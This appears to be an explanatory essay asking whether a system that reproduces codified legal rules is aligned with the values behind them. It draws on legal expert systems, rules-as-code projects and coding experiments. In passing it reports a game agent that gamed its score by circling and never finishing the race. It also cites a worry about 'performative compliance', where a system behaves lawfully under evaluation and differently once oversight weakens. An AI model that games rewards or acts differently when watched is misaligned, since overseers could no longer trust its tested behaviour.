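# Is reproducing codified rules the same as aligning a system with the values behind them?

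## Rules, purposes, values and the argument that joins them

Value alignment means that a computer system acts as the relevant values require, including in cases its makers did not foresee. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it mostly concerns systems that learn their behaviour from data. It applies just as well to an ordinary program that a government office uses to work out who gets a pension.

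Law is a natural place to look for the values, because legislatures spend a great deal of time arguing about what matters and then write codified rules. A codified rule is one that someone with authority or expertise has put into fixed words, usually a section of a statute but sometimes an expert's written checklist. All the codified rules that a system has to apply make up its rule set. Suppose that programmers give a computer a rule set and it then gives the answers that follow from the rules. One might conclude that the computer is aligned with the values for which the rules exist.

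Legal scholars and AI researchers have recently taken up the general idea. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that the study of how judges should decide cases has the same basic structure as the science of getting AI models to conform to human values. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey work in this field, including attempts to teach AI systems the methods judges use to interpret unclear texts. In the part of the field most relevant here, the content of legal rules is itself the target, and a system is legally aligned if it complies with those rules.

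### The hospital-visit benefit

A small example makes the terms easier to hold on to. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. No government ever paid it. Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, wanted rules that were completely known, because in a real and poorly understood area of law nobody could check whether a computer had found the right grounds for its decisions. A claimant qualifies only if all six of these conditions hold:

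1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five contribution years.
3. The claimant is the patient's husband or wife.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has capital of no more than £3,000.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

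Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, put these conditions into logical notation. Writing C₁ to C₆ for the six, the rule set becomes a single line:

Eligible(x) ⟺ C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ∧ C₃(x) ∧ C₄(x) ∧ C₅(x) ∧ C₆(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the claim fails if any one condition fails. Marriage and absence are yes-or-no conditions, and capital has a simple ceiling. Age and distance are harder because the effect of each depends on another fact. Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65. A home 70 miles from the hospital disqualifies the wife of an in-patient but meets the distance condition for the wife of an out-patient.

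A rule's purpose is the particular result its makers wanted it to achieve. Bench-Capon's experiment needed no purpose beyond the one phrase about expenses, so we can suppose that the rule was meant to help older people with little money visit a spouse in hospital. A value is what makes such a result worth having. Here the value is relief of need, and perhaps also the good that a sick person and a spouse get from each other's company. Purpose and value are distinct, because a legislature could serve the same value through a different measure, such as free buses to hospitals.

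### From a value to a trained model

A chain connects a value to a working computer system: the value, the purpose, the statute, an official guideline on applying the statute, a version that a computer can run, and a model that has learned from that version's answers. Engineers have a similar but shorter chain. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), a Dutch research institute, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013 that designers build a "value hierarchy", translating values into norms and norms into design requirements. One of his examples is a system for keeping chickens. The legal chain involves more people, and something can be lost each time one hands the work to the next.

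The purpose is narrower than the value. People can be in need whichever side of 60 they are on and whether or not they are married, and an unmarried partner of forty years may need the bus fare as badly as a wife does. A legislature with a limited budget may have good reason to choose the narrower purpose, but that choice still leaves part of the value unserved.

The drafters then have to turn the purpose into conditions that an official can check. "Small means" becomes a ceiling on capital, which a retired surgeon with a large pension and £2,000 in the bank meets. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not, as the ceiling does, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. The distance condition, which Bench-Capon concedes is "somewhat peculiar", is under-inclusive because it shuts out the spouse of an in-patient 70 miles away, who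 presumably faces the higher fare.

It can also be unclear what a rule's words cover, such as whether a claimant is "absent from the United Kingdom" after a weekend in Calais. Legal theorists say that ordinary words have open texture, which means that their application is unsettled in cases nobody thought of. Bench-Capon's conditions, as the experiment used them, have no open texture because each one draws a sharp line. Real statutes rarely draw such sharp lines, so departments issue guidelines. If a guideline tells staff to treat four weeks abroad as absence, their decisions will be more consistent, but the department chose that period, not the legislature. If the statute had left officials discretion, meaning authority to decide a case on its merits where the rules do not dictate the answer, the guideline has taken some of it away.

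An encoding is a version of the rule set that a computer can run, and the word also refers to the work of producing one. Some governments now publish or even draft laws in this form, a practice known as rules as code. A small slip in encoding can change who qualifies for the benefit. Steging and colleagues write that a claimant's capital must not be more than £3,000, but their formula requires it to be less than £3,000. A claimant with exactly £3,000 therefore qualifies under the written rule but not under the formula. The difference does not affect their experiments.

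The last link exists only when developers train a model instead of running the encoding directly. They generate thousands of claims, use the encoding to decide them, and train the model to find a pattern in the facts and outcomes. They can then measure output match, the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the rule set. Output match covers only the model's decisions and not their rationale, meaning the conditions or reasons on which a decision actually rests. Steging and colleagues use "rationale" for any knowledge that could justify the decision, such as the rule applied. A model can get the decisions right on a different rationale, as Bench-Capon's networks did when they scored about 99 per cent while ignoring two of the six conditions.

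Losses along the chain do not always accumulate. A sensible guideline can correct a clumsy statute, for instance by telling staff to disregard money that a claimant has set aside for a funeral. But a programmer who encodes the rules from the statute alone will leave that correction out.

### What a system can be aligned with

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define "values" and use people's preferences as a stand-in. An earlier paper by Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gives a clearer account. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the problem into a technical part (how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do) and a normative part (what it ought to do, and who decides). For the normative part, Gabriel distinguishes six things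 a system might be aligned with. The right-hand column below applies each to the hospital-visit benefit.

| Target | The system does | In the hospital-visit benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what someone tells it to do | pays whoever meets the six conditions as written |
| Expressed intentions | what that person means by the instructions | treats "absent" as the drafters meant it |
| Revealed preferences | what people's behaviour suggests they prefer | copies the pattern of officials' past awards |
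| Informed preferences | what people would want if rational and informed | applies the conditions the legislature would have chosen had it known the fares |
| Interests | what is objectively good for someone | pays whenever the money would do the claimant good |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, by an individual's or a society's standard | relieves need, fairly between one claimant and another |

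Gabriel finds a problem with every target except the last. A system can follow instructions too literally. A program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are better, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and a fast system will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention. Revealed preferences include preferences for things that harm the chooser, and there are few of them to learn from for rare events such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a click on a link need not reflect what the person values. Informed preferences, the ones a person would have with better information, could still include a wish to hurt someone. Stealing may be in a person's interests,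 but that does not entitle them to steal.

A system that reproduces a rule set has instructions as its alignment target. These instructions are general and come from a legislature, and their drafters worked hard to make the words carry the intention, so the gap between what they said and what they meant should be narrower than with a casual command. A model trained on answers from an encoding of the rules has the same target, but learns it indirectly, from a sample of what the instructions produce. If developers trained it on officials' past decisions instead, its target would shift to the officials' revealed preferences, including their habits and prejudices.

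Aligning a system with values raises the question of whose values to use. Gabriel points out that in practice nobody can align a system with value itself, only with some set of beliefs about value. This helps explain the appeal of law, since an enacted statute is a public record of what a society, or at least its legislature, could agree on.

### The argument in four premises

Several writers have built on that appeal. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, holds that law-making turns "opaque human goals and values into legible directives", and that the target of AI alignment should be democratically endorsed law. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, goes further and treats democratic law and consensus ethics as essentially equivalent. In Johnston's picture a legal system has a core of moral values, which is its spirit, inside a large shell of detailed law, which is its letter.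 O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to design AI agents that obey human laws. Add to this family of views a claim about testing, and the result is an argument that a high output match shows a system to be aligned:

1. The rule set is a correct statement of what the law requires.
2. What the law requires serves the values behind it.
3. A system that matches the rule set on tests will match it elsewhere.
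4. Acting as the values require is all that alignment consists in.

Suppose a program's answers match the six conditions on every test claim. By the premise about testing, they will also match on untested claims. If the conditions state the law correctly, the program gives the answers the law requires, and if the law serves its values, those answers relieve need as they should. According to the last premise, alignment requires nothing more, so the program is aligned.

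**The rule set states the law.** This premise holds only if the rule set is accurate, complete and current. An amendment last month, or a court ruling on what counts as capital, would make the six conditions a false statement of the law. The premise also requires a settled method of interpreting statutes. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of method, for example between sticking to the text and reading it in light of its purpose, among the decisions that designers must make before a system can comply with law at all. On some theories, the rule set would also need to include general principles. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges properly draw on principles such as justice and fairness, and the six conditions contain none.

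**The law serves its values.** This could mean that the law serves them on the whole or in every case. If the benefit relieves need on the whole but turns away some people it was meant for, a program that applies it perfectly acts as the value requires on the whole. The program is aligned in every case only if the law gets every case right. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) shows that a rule's fit with a value can be measured separately from obedience to the rule. It defines fit as the average change in how well the value is satisfied, across the steps of all the courses of events the rule allows. In its example of a self-driving car, "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22, though a car could follow either rule without breaching it.

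Another question is which values count. Nay grants that law partly reflects who held political power when it was made, and is an imperfect aggregate of what citizens want. Kolt and colleagues write that law encodes "only a small subset of a community's values", and they regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. The premise covers only the values behind the law, so the conclusion would cover courtesy to an anxious claimant, for example, only if courtesy were one of those values.

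The phrase "what the law requires" occurs in both of these premises and has to mean the same thing in each. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises this problem against O'Keefe and colleagues. A system that optimises for the letter of the law may satisfy its wording but defeat its function, whereas a system that follows the spirit must work out the purpose behind the rules, which in Hernandez Delgado's view "collapses back into value alignment". If the phrase means the letter of the law, a rule set can state it exactly, but the argument then has to show that the letter serves the values. The spirit of the law serves those values almost by definition, but is much harder to state correctly as a list of written conditions.

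**A match on tests will hold elsewhere.** No one can test every possible claim. In the version that Steging and colleagues use, with ages from 0 to 100, capital from £0 to £10,000 and distances up to 100 miles, all in whole numbers, the relevant facts can combine in about 52 billion ways. Bench-Capon tested on 2,000 claims. A sample of that size can still be good evidence if the test claims resemble the ones the office will receive, and if whatever made the system agree on the test claims also applies to the real ones. An auditor can check what produced the agreement by reading the conditions in a hand-written encoding, but has to judge a trained model mostly by its answers. Hernandez Delgado also worries that advanced AI agents may show "performative compliance", in which a system has learned to behave lawfully under evaluation but behaves otherwise once oversight weakens.

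**Alignment is a matter of acting as the values require.** This is true only if a system's reasons matter solely through their effect on what it does. If two officials would pay the same claimants in every possible case, one out of concern for them and the other out of fear of dismissal, the premise makes them equally aligned. Kolt and colleagues discuss a different ideal, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a system would accept law as a standard for its conduct and not merely avoid sanctions. Anyone who thinks alignment includes such acceptance will reject the premise, however good the conduct. Defining value alignment by how a system acts gives the premise some support. That definition also covers cases nobody foresaw, including some where the written rules give no answer.

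## Legal expert systems and what reproducing a rule set involves

Programmers began turning statutes into software in the 1970s and called many of the results legal expert systems. Their experience bears on the argument's first premise, that the rule set states the law correctly. An expert system holds knowledge of a subject as explicit rules, which a separate, general-purpose program applies to the facts of a case. The design came from science and medicine, where a system called Mycin recommended antimicrobial drugs.

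TAXMAN, by the American legal scholar L. Thorne McCarty, applied rules of corporate tax law, and its successor, TAXMAN II, focused on reasoning from past cases. The Latent Damage System of 1988, by Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind, dealt with time limits for suing over damage discovered late. This was a small area of law, covered by six pages of dense legislation according to Leith (2010) in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*.

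The best-known program of this kind answers questions about British citizenship. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues built it at Imperial College London in 1983 and describe how in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). Routen and Bench-Capon, in *Hierarchical formalizations* (1991), think it did more than any other project to popularize encoding legislation in logic. Most of the projects that followed, including Esplex in Florence, were European, according to Tiscornia's *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference* (1995).

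### Asking an expert or reading the statute

Builders of expert systems usually got their rules by interviewing an expert, which was slow because experts find it hard to say how they reach their conclusions. Because law is already written down, the Imperial College team skipped the interviews and encoded the text of the Act.

Using the text has a further advantage, which Routen and Bench-Capon illustrate with a British pension. The statute gives it to people who were over pensionable age (65 for men, 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. An expert asked in August 1978 might have said that it goes to men over 95 and women over 90. A system built on that answer would have had a high output match at the time, agreeing with the statute about nearly everyone alive, because age and date of birth happened to pick out the same people. No test run that August would have shown the difference between the two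 rules, but within a year the system would have been paying the wrong people. A man born in early 1884, for example, turned 95 in early 1979 but was only 64 on 5 July 1948.

### From a question back to the facts

Sergot and colleagues chose the British Nationality Act 1981 partly because it was controversial and created several new kinds of citizenship. The Act was also convenient because it is largely self-contained and, when they started work, the courts had not yet ruled on it.

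Section 1(1) covers most children born in the United Kingdom. As a rule for a computer, it comes to this. Person x acquires British citizenship on date y, under section 1(1), if:

- x was born in the United Kingdom;
- the date of the birth was y;
- y is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force;
- some person z is a parent of x; and
- on date y, z was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

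The letters are variables that can stand for any person or date. Every rule in the program has the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and … Bₙ", where A is the one conclusion and the Bs are any number of conditions. A fact, such as "William is Peter's father", is a rule with no conditions. Prolog, the programming language the team used, treats each rule as a procedure that shows A by showing each of the Bs.

In the team's sample session, the program determines whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. It looks for a rule that would establish this and checks the rule's conditions in order. If another rule defines a condition, as one does for "settled", the program checks that rule's conditions. It works out some things itself, such as whether one date comes before another, and prompts the user for the rest. The user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that his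 father is William. The program then runs a similar search to establish William's status on the day of the birth. William was born in 1952, before the Act, and his citizenship depends on his status under the older law on 31 December 1982. The user supplies that status and confirms that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship. The program reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

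A user who types "why" at any prompt sees the rule that needs the missing fact. Typing "how" after the result shows the rules and facts that led to it. These answers accurately record the program's reasoning, and Bench-Capon's networks in the hospital-visit experiment could not provide such a record. But the record doesn't include the reasons for the rules. It shows that William's status made Peter a citizen, but nothing in the program represents why a parent's status should matter to a child's nationality.

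### Five hundred rules

Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the encoding in July and August 1983 without help from a lawyer. It covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and the team estimated that the complete program would have about 500 rules. That was too many for their small computers, so the version they demonstrated contained about 150. They tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

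The team repeatedly had to revise its early rules as it reached later parts of the Act. Under section 50, a man counts as the father of his legitimate children only, but under section 47, a child becomes legitimate if the parents marry after the birth. So under the Act, a man can become a child's father years after the child is born. The team had to change every rule with the condition "z is a parent of x" to specify the date on which z was a parent.

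Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A computer can derive what follows from axioms, but no similarly rigorous method shows that they are the right axioms, and the only way to find out is trial and error. Even if a program applies 500 rules correctly, someone still has to check those rules against the statute.

### Good character and the Home Secretary's discretion

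Some of the Act's conditions are too vague to encode in this way. An applicant may need to be "of good character", to have a "reasonable excuse" or to have "sufficient knowledge of English", and the Act defines none of these phrases. They appear only at the lowest level of detail, after the program has dealt with dates, places and parents. The simplest treatment is to assume that the vague condition holds and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The team considered adding rules of thumb from past cases but chose not to.

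The user therefore decides whether Peter's character is good. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what a phrase like "good character" means, so a result based on a user's reading may not survive a challenge. The objection applies equally to an official who fills in a paper form, but it limits what output match can measure here. If two officials disagree about Peter's character, the program will give each an answer based on that official's opinion, and both answers will match the rule set.

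The team treated discretion similarly. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another for the extension, with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. The encoding records that the discretion was used, but the minister still decides the grounds for using it.

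### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless the contrary is shown, the law treats such a child as born in the country, after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or was settled there. The child then qualifies under section 1(1). Foundlings usually have no papers or known parents, and the clause exists so that this does not leave them without citizenship.

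The word "not" caused the trouble. Prolog, as the team used it, could handle "not Q" only by trying every available way of showing Q and treating "not Q" as true if they all failed. Programmers call this negation as failure. It is safe when the program has all the relevant information, just as a passenger can infer that there is no train at 3.15 if a complete timetable doesn't list one. The team relied on it for exceptions, so if the program could not show that an exception applied to somebody, it assumed that none did.

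For the foundling, the team's first attempt turned "unless the contrary is shown" into the condition *not [the child was not born to a qualifying parent]*. A qualifying parent is one who was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth. Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are, and that the program reads both "nots" as failure to show:

1. The program tries to show that the child has a qualifying parent. It has no information about either parent, so the attempt fails.
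2. Because the attempt failed, the program treats "the child was not born to a qualifying parent" as true.
3. The condition requires that statement to be one the program cannot show. The program has just shown it, so the condition fails.
4. The program does not grant citizenship under section 1(2).

Sergot and colleagues call this "exactly the opposite of what is intended by the act". Reading both "nots" in the ordinary logical sense does not help, because they cancel out and require the child to have a qualifying parent. A child who could be proved to have one would have little need of section 1(2). In the right reading, the inner "not" means that the child really has no qualifying parent, and the outer "not" means that nobody has shown this.

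Prolog could not express the difference directly, so the team removed the inner "not" by replacing "not born in the U.K." with "born outside the U.K.", a positive statement that the program would need evidence to establish. The condition about parents took more work. In the new version, the program can show that a child has no qualifying parent only if it has identified a father and a mother and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot show this, and the child becomes a citizen.

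| What the user knows about the parents | First encoding | Repaired encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is known | refuses | grants |
| One is known and does not qualify, the other is unknown | refuses | grants |
| One is known and qualifies | grants | grants |
| Both are known and neither qualifies | refuses | refuses |

The two encodings agree whenever both parents are known. An auditor who tested them only on children with complete records would find that their outputs matched perfectly, and would miss the error, which occurs in exactly the cases Parliament wrote the clause to cover.

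Even the repaired version needed a shortcut. To establish that a known parent does not qualify, the program would need rules for every way a person can fail to be a citizen or settled, and there were too many. The team had the program ask the user instead, but only once both parents had been identified.

The team noticed that their first reading of section 1(2) was wrong by applying the rule to a child with two unknown parents, a case where they already knew what the answer should be. They knew the answer because they understood what the clause was for. The wording alone did not reveal the error, since "unless the contrary is shown" does not distinguish one kind of "not" from another. They also relied on the ordinary fact that everyone has exactly one father and one mother, which the drafters had no need to include in the Act.

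The team gave the program some better conditions but none of this understanding. If a new clause raised the same difficulty in other words, the program could not detect it, and a person would have to find it again. The episode is also evidence against a sharp contrast between matching rules and serving their purpose, because the team needed to understand the purpose to state the rule correctly.

In another case, the purpose did not help. Suppose the police trace the foundling's parents years later and find that neither qualified under the Act. The program's earlier conclusion rested on the absence of information, so when the user enters the new facts, the program no longer concludes that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this and thought the drafters had not foreseen it. The program still gives an answer, but that answer is a by-product of how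 negation as failure works.

### What the team claimed, and Leith's attack

Sergot and colleagues wrote that they had "not addressed the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". They aimed to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They also thought that encoding a bill could help its drafters see its consequences before it became law. Officials who had worked on the Act made a similar observation when the team demonstrated the program in January 1984.

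The strongest attack came from Philip Leith, who had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems and then lost faith in them. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, Leith (1986) set out to "dispute the power of logical programming". He said the Imperial College team had "a muddled view of the legal process".

Leith returned to the argument in 2010, describing law as contests between two sides. On this account, a statute's meaning in practice depends on the arguments each side can afford and on the judge who hears them. Barristers whom Leith and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules. One said that in licensing law the courts had ruled on every word of the statute. Leith imagines two users of expert systems waving rival printouts at a judge, and calls the picture ludicrous.

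The objection is a good one against a program that claims to predict lawsuits, but it has less force against one that decides routine claims, because most decisions under a statute never reach a court. In the 1980s, the clerks who applied British welfare law had no formal legal training and worked from an official manual. They had to apply a great many rules consistently, which is closer to what the nationality program did.

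Leith also complains that the team treated counterfactuals as simple if-then statements, although logicians have long warned that "if … then" in ordinary language does not behave like the symbol that represents it. The warning is fair, and the foundling case shows that "not" needs the same care. But the complaint is wrong about the 1986 article. Sergot and colleagues use "counterfactual" for phrases in the Act about people who would have become citizens if they had not died. They call these phrases notoriously difficult, and they wrote additional rules by hand to cover them.

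*The Guardian* reported Leith's criticisms in March 1987, and Kowalski replied in the same newspaper on 16 April. Sergot returned to the dispute in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski and, by Leith's account, judged Leith wrong on most or all counts. Routen and Bench-Capon defend the approach more fully. They write that they know of nobody who believes deduction from an encoded statute is the whole of legal reasoning, though critics had attributed that view to people in the field. They consider an encoding one useful component, from which users can learn what follows from the rules before deciding for themselves what to do about it.

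That is a fair summary of the 1986 article, but members of the group had earlier been less careful. Leith quotes Kowalski's 1980 claim that only one language was suitable for representing information, and Sergot's 1982 claim that a law expressed in logic "can function as a program which interprets the law". By 2001 Kowalski accepted that logic programming had fallen short of its most ambitious promises.

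### A harder statute

The Nationality Act may also have been an unusually easy case. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (1987), by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues including Sergot, reported on a project that addressed this objection using the rules for Supplementary Benefit, then the last safety net of the British welfare system. The rules filled about 600 pages, of which about 120 determined who could claim. Two people with no previous experience encoded roughly 90 per cent of those 120 pages in two months, in 450 clauses.

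The speed did not greatly impress the team, who had worked without a legal expert and conceded that they might have missed some problems. One of the awkward problems they did notice was a circular definition. A regulation defined full-time work as at least 35 hours a week, with an exception for anyone "working within the meaning of" that same definition who was self-employed. Encoded literally, the definition and the exception depend on each other, so the program loops. Removing the circularity in the obvious way leaves an exception that applies to nobody. The team had to give the phrase one meaning here and another elsewhere in the regulations.

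A second regulation concerned capital that a claimant receives in instalments. In the team's formula, an instalment counts as capital if and only if adding it keeps the claimant's total at or below £3,000. Take a claimant who has £2,000 and receives instalments of £500 and £600. Whichever one the clerk considers first counts as capital, and adding the other would then take the total over the limit. The total is therefore either £2,500 or £2,600, and the formula does not determine which. Bench-Capon and colleagues also list totals of £2,000 and £3,100, which fit the regulation as their paper prints it, with a "not" that reverses the test, but do not fit the formula. The team understood that such a pair of payments did not arise in practice. If one did, there would be no single correct answer to test the system's output against.

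### Did legal expert systems fail?

Leith concluded in 2010 that the legal expert systems of the 1980s had no success at all. Leith blames public money for much of the enthusiasm, since the government's Alvey Programme spent £200 million on computing research and favoured this approach. A system called CASE, meant to help magistrates with sentencing, never got beyond demonstrations. Its designer thought magistrates would welcome having the rules laid out for them, but Leith doubts that the rules were the difficult part of their work. Even the medical system Mycin went unused when its makers moved it from the laboratory to hospital wards.

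Yet programs that apply encoded rules are now common. Millions of people prepare their tax returns with software that calculates what they owe from the facts they enter, and charities offer online calculators that estimate which benefits a household can claim. Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, mention Oracle Policy Modelling, a commercial language for encoding policies with roots in logic programming. They also describe RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that the Dutch Tax Administration had used for about a decade to automate tax law. Kowalski is not a neutral source, but the Administration's use of the language is a matter of fact. RegelSpraak's designers at first deliberately avoided "if … then", but over the years all its rules came to have the form "result if conditions", like those in the nationality program.

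Leith anticipates this sort of reply and says that the supposed successes are not much different from a list of boxes to tick. In Leith's view, the online symptom checker of NHS Direct, a British health advice service, was a simple decision tree of a kind that existed long before expert systems. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a legal expert system. Leith is right that nobody in the 1980s built one with a lawyer's tactical sense, but many systems apply a rule set to facts that a user supplies, and "a list of boxes" reasonably describes what they contain.

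Interest in the more ambitious version continues. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, argues that people need far more legal help than lawyers can supply and that logic programming is a good way to automate some of it. Existing systems suggest how far such automation could go. A tax program can calculate what a shopkeeper owes under the rules, but a shopkeeper deciding whether to fight the tax office over a disputed expense still needs an adviser.

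## Why turning a law into code is an act of interpretation

The nationality program was a single team's encoding, so nobody could see how a second team would have handled the same Act. Researchers have since given one legal text to several people or teams and compared the programs they wrote. If two programs give different answers in the same case, either at least one is wrong or the law has no settled answer for that case. Both possibilities cast doubt on the premise that the rule set matches what the law requires.

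### Rules as code

Most rules-as-code projects translate a law that is already in force. OpenFisca, an open-source program that began in France in 2011, uses such translations to calculate taxes and benefits. The alternative is to draft the text and the code together, so that a problem in the code can still lead to a change in the text. Officials in New Zealand tried this in 2018 under the name Better Rules, with policy staff, legal drafters and programmers working as one team. A 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought the idea to a wider audience.

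In *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, McBride and Diver rank projects that turn law into code by how much they affect the law itself. Those with the least effect only label the parts of a statute so that a computer can find its sections and cross-references, which doesn't require anyone to decide what the sections mean. Others use code to check a set of rules for logical faults, or draft the code alongside the text. The most ambitious write laws for computers from the start, in languages designed for that purpose.

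People who translate existing law can at least make their choices easy to check. In Catala, a language from the French research institute Inria, programmers write each piece of code next to the article of law it translates, so a lawyer can read the two together. According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the designers of M++, a language for the French tax code, want the program to reach the same result as the tax code in the same way, clause by clause. When parliament amends a clause, a programmer should be able to see which lines to change.

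M++ is also suited to mathematical proof. Discover Magazine's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* describes a language for legal text so tightly prescribed that it works like an algorithm. "Provably correct" means only that a program does what its specification requires. Somebody still has to check that specification against the statute, as with the rules of the nationality program.

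### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Some laws should be easier to interpret than others. Surden argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that legal outcomes are more predictable in some contexts than in others. On this view, a computer model of the rules can work where officials have little room to reach different conclusions, as with most personal income tax.

A speed limit ought to be one of the easiest laws to turn into code. It contains one number, and it usually makes no difference whether the driver meant to exceed it. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, three of them from the US military academy at West Point, presented an experiment in automating speed limit enforcement. They took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, prepared a realistic set of speed limits for the trip, and assigned 52 computer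 science students at the academy to write software that would issue mock tickets. The students had two weeks and worked separately.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that everyone had the same data, yet the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. To see how, suppose the limit is 30 miles per hour and the sensor records seven speeds in a row: 31, 33, 29, 34, 38, 36 and 30.

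| How the programmer applies the limit | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One offence for every reading above 30 | 5 |
| One offence for each unbroken stretch above 30 | 2 |
| One offence for the whole journey | 1 |
| No offence unless the car is more than 10 miles per hour over | 0 |

Legislators wrote speeding laws for police officers who would stop a car once and write one ticket, so they had no reason to decide how many offences there are in a continuous record of a car's speed. The students had to decide this themselves, because a speed limit of 30 doesn't specify how to count offences.

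Whether to tolerate small excesses is a separate question from what the law forbids. Police officers usually overlook the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report from the meeting where the team presented its results, lists whether to punish minor violations among the choices the programmers faced. Tolerating them may be sensible, since on hilly stretches the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. But this tolerance is a police habit, and a limit of 30 forbids 31 as clearly as it forbids 50. A student whose program issued a ticket at 31 had therefore stated the prohibition correctly. The number of offences in a drive, however, is a question about the law itself, and if that question has an answer, some of the students must have been wrong.

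Police habits also matter for Surden's test. Traffic stops may have predictable outcomes partly because officers share a sense of what is worth a ticket. Programmers working only from the statute don't have that sense, so they can write 52 different programs for a law that is predictable in practice.

The team gave the groups different instructions. The group told to implement "the letter of the law" in particular found that its programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Another group got a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the team's conclusion that programs can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions, such as writing a specification and testing rigorously. A specification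 should make the programs more alike, since two reviewers have already settled for the students what counts as one offence, but the reviewers may have settled it incorrectly.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Legal scholars have debated since the 2000s whether machines should enforce rules to the letter. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, write that some laws carry "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". Engineers sometimes build in a little of that leniency. For example, red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, likewise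 finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the technology that enforces it. In both cases, somebody had to choose the size of the gap, and that choice does not appear in the written rule.

### A bankruptcy rule, with and without a lawyer

The West Point students had no legal training, and critics of legal software often recommend putting a lawyer on the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested that advice on 15 small teams in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024). Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, mostly students. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

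Each team received part of section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy frees people from many of their debts, but this section lists debts they must still repay. The excerpt covered debts from fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support such as child support, and student loans, except when repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependents. The teams had up to five hours to build a web page that asks members of the public about their situation and predicts whether the provision applies to them.

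All courts read the excerpt as treating the debts separately, so somebody who owes child support and also has a student loan needs an answer about each. Only two of the 15 tools advised users correctly and completely on all three types of debt, one from a computer science team and the other from a mixed team.

The computer scientists found the job easy. "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple," one said. Their median time on legal research was about seven minutes, compared with 31 for the law students. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text meant. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their tools stopped before reaching any question about student loans.

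The law students made no such mistakes when they talked about the statute, but errors arose when they passed their understanding on. Most wrote an outline of questions or drew a flowchart, and their programming partners followed it even where it was vague or incomplete. In one flowchart, the path ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. When another law student pointed out that a tool was jumping to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool as it was. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

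In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked how the program's files fitted together, and finally handed over instructions already written as a chain of "if" and "else if" statements. The partner's questions about the law changed the design.

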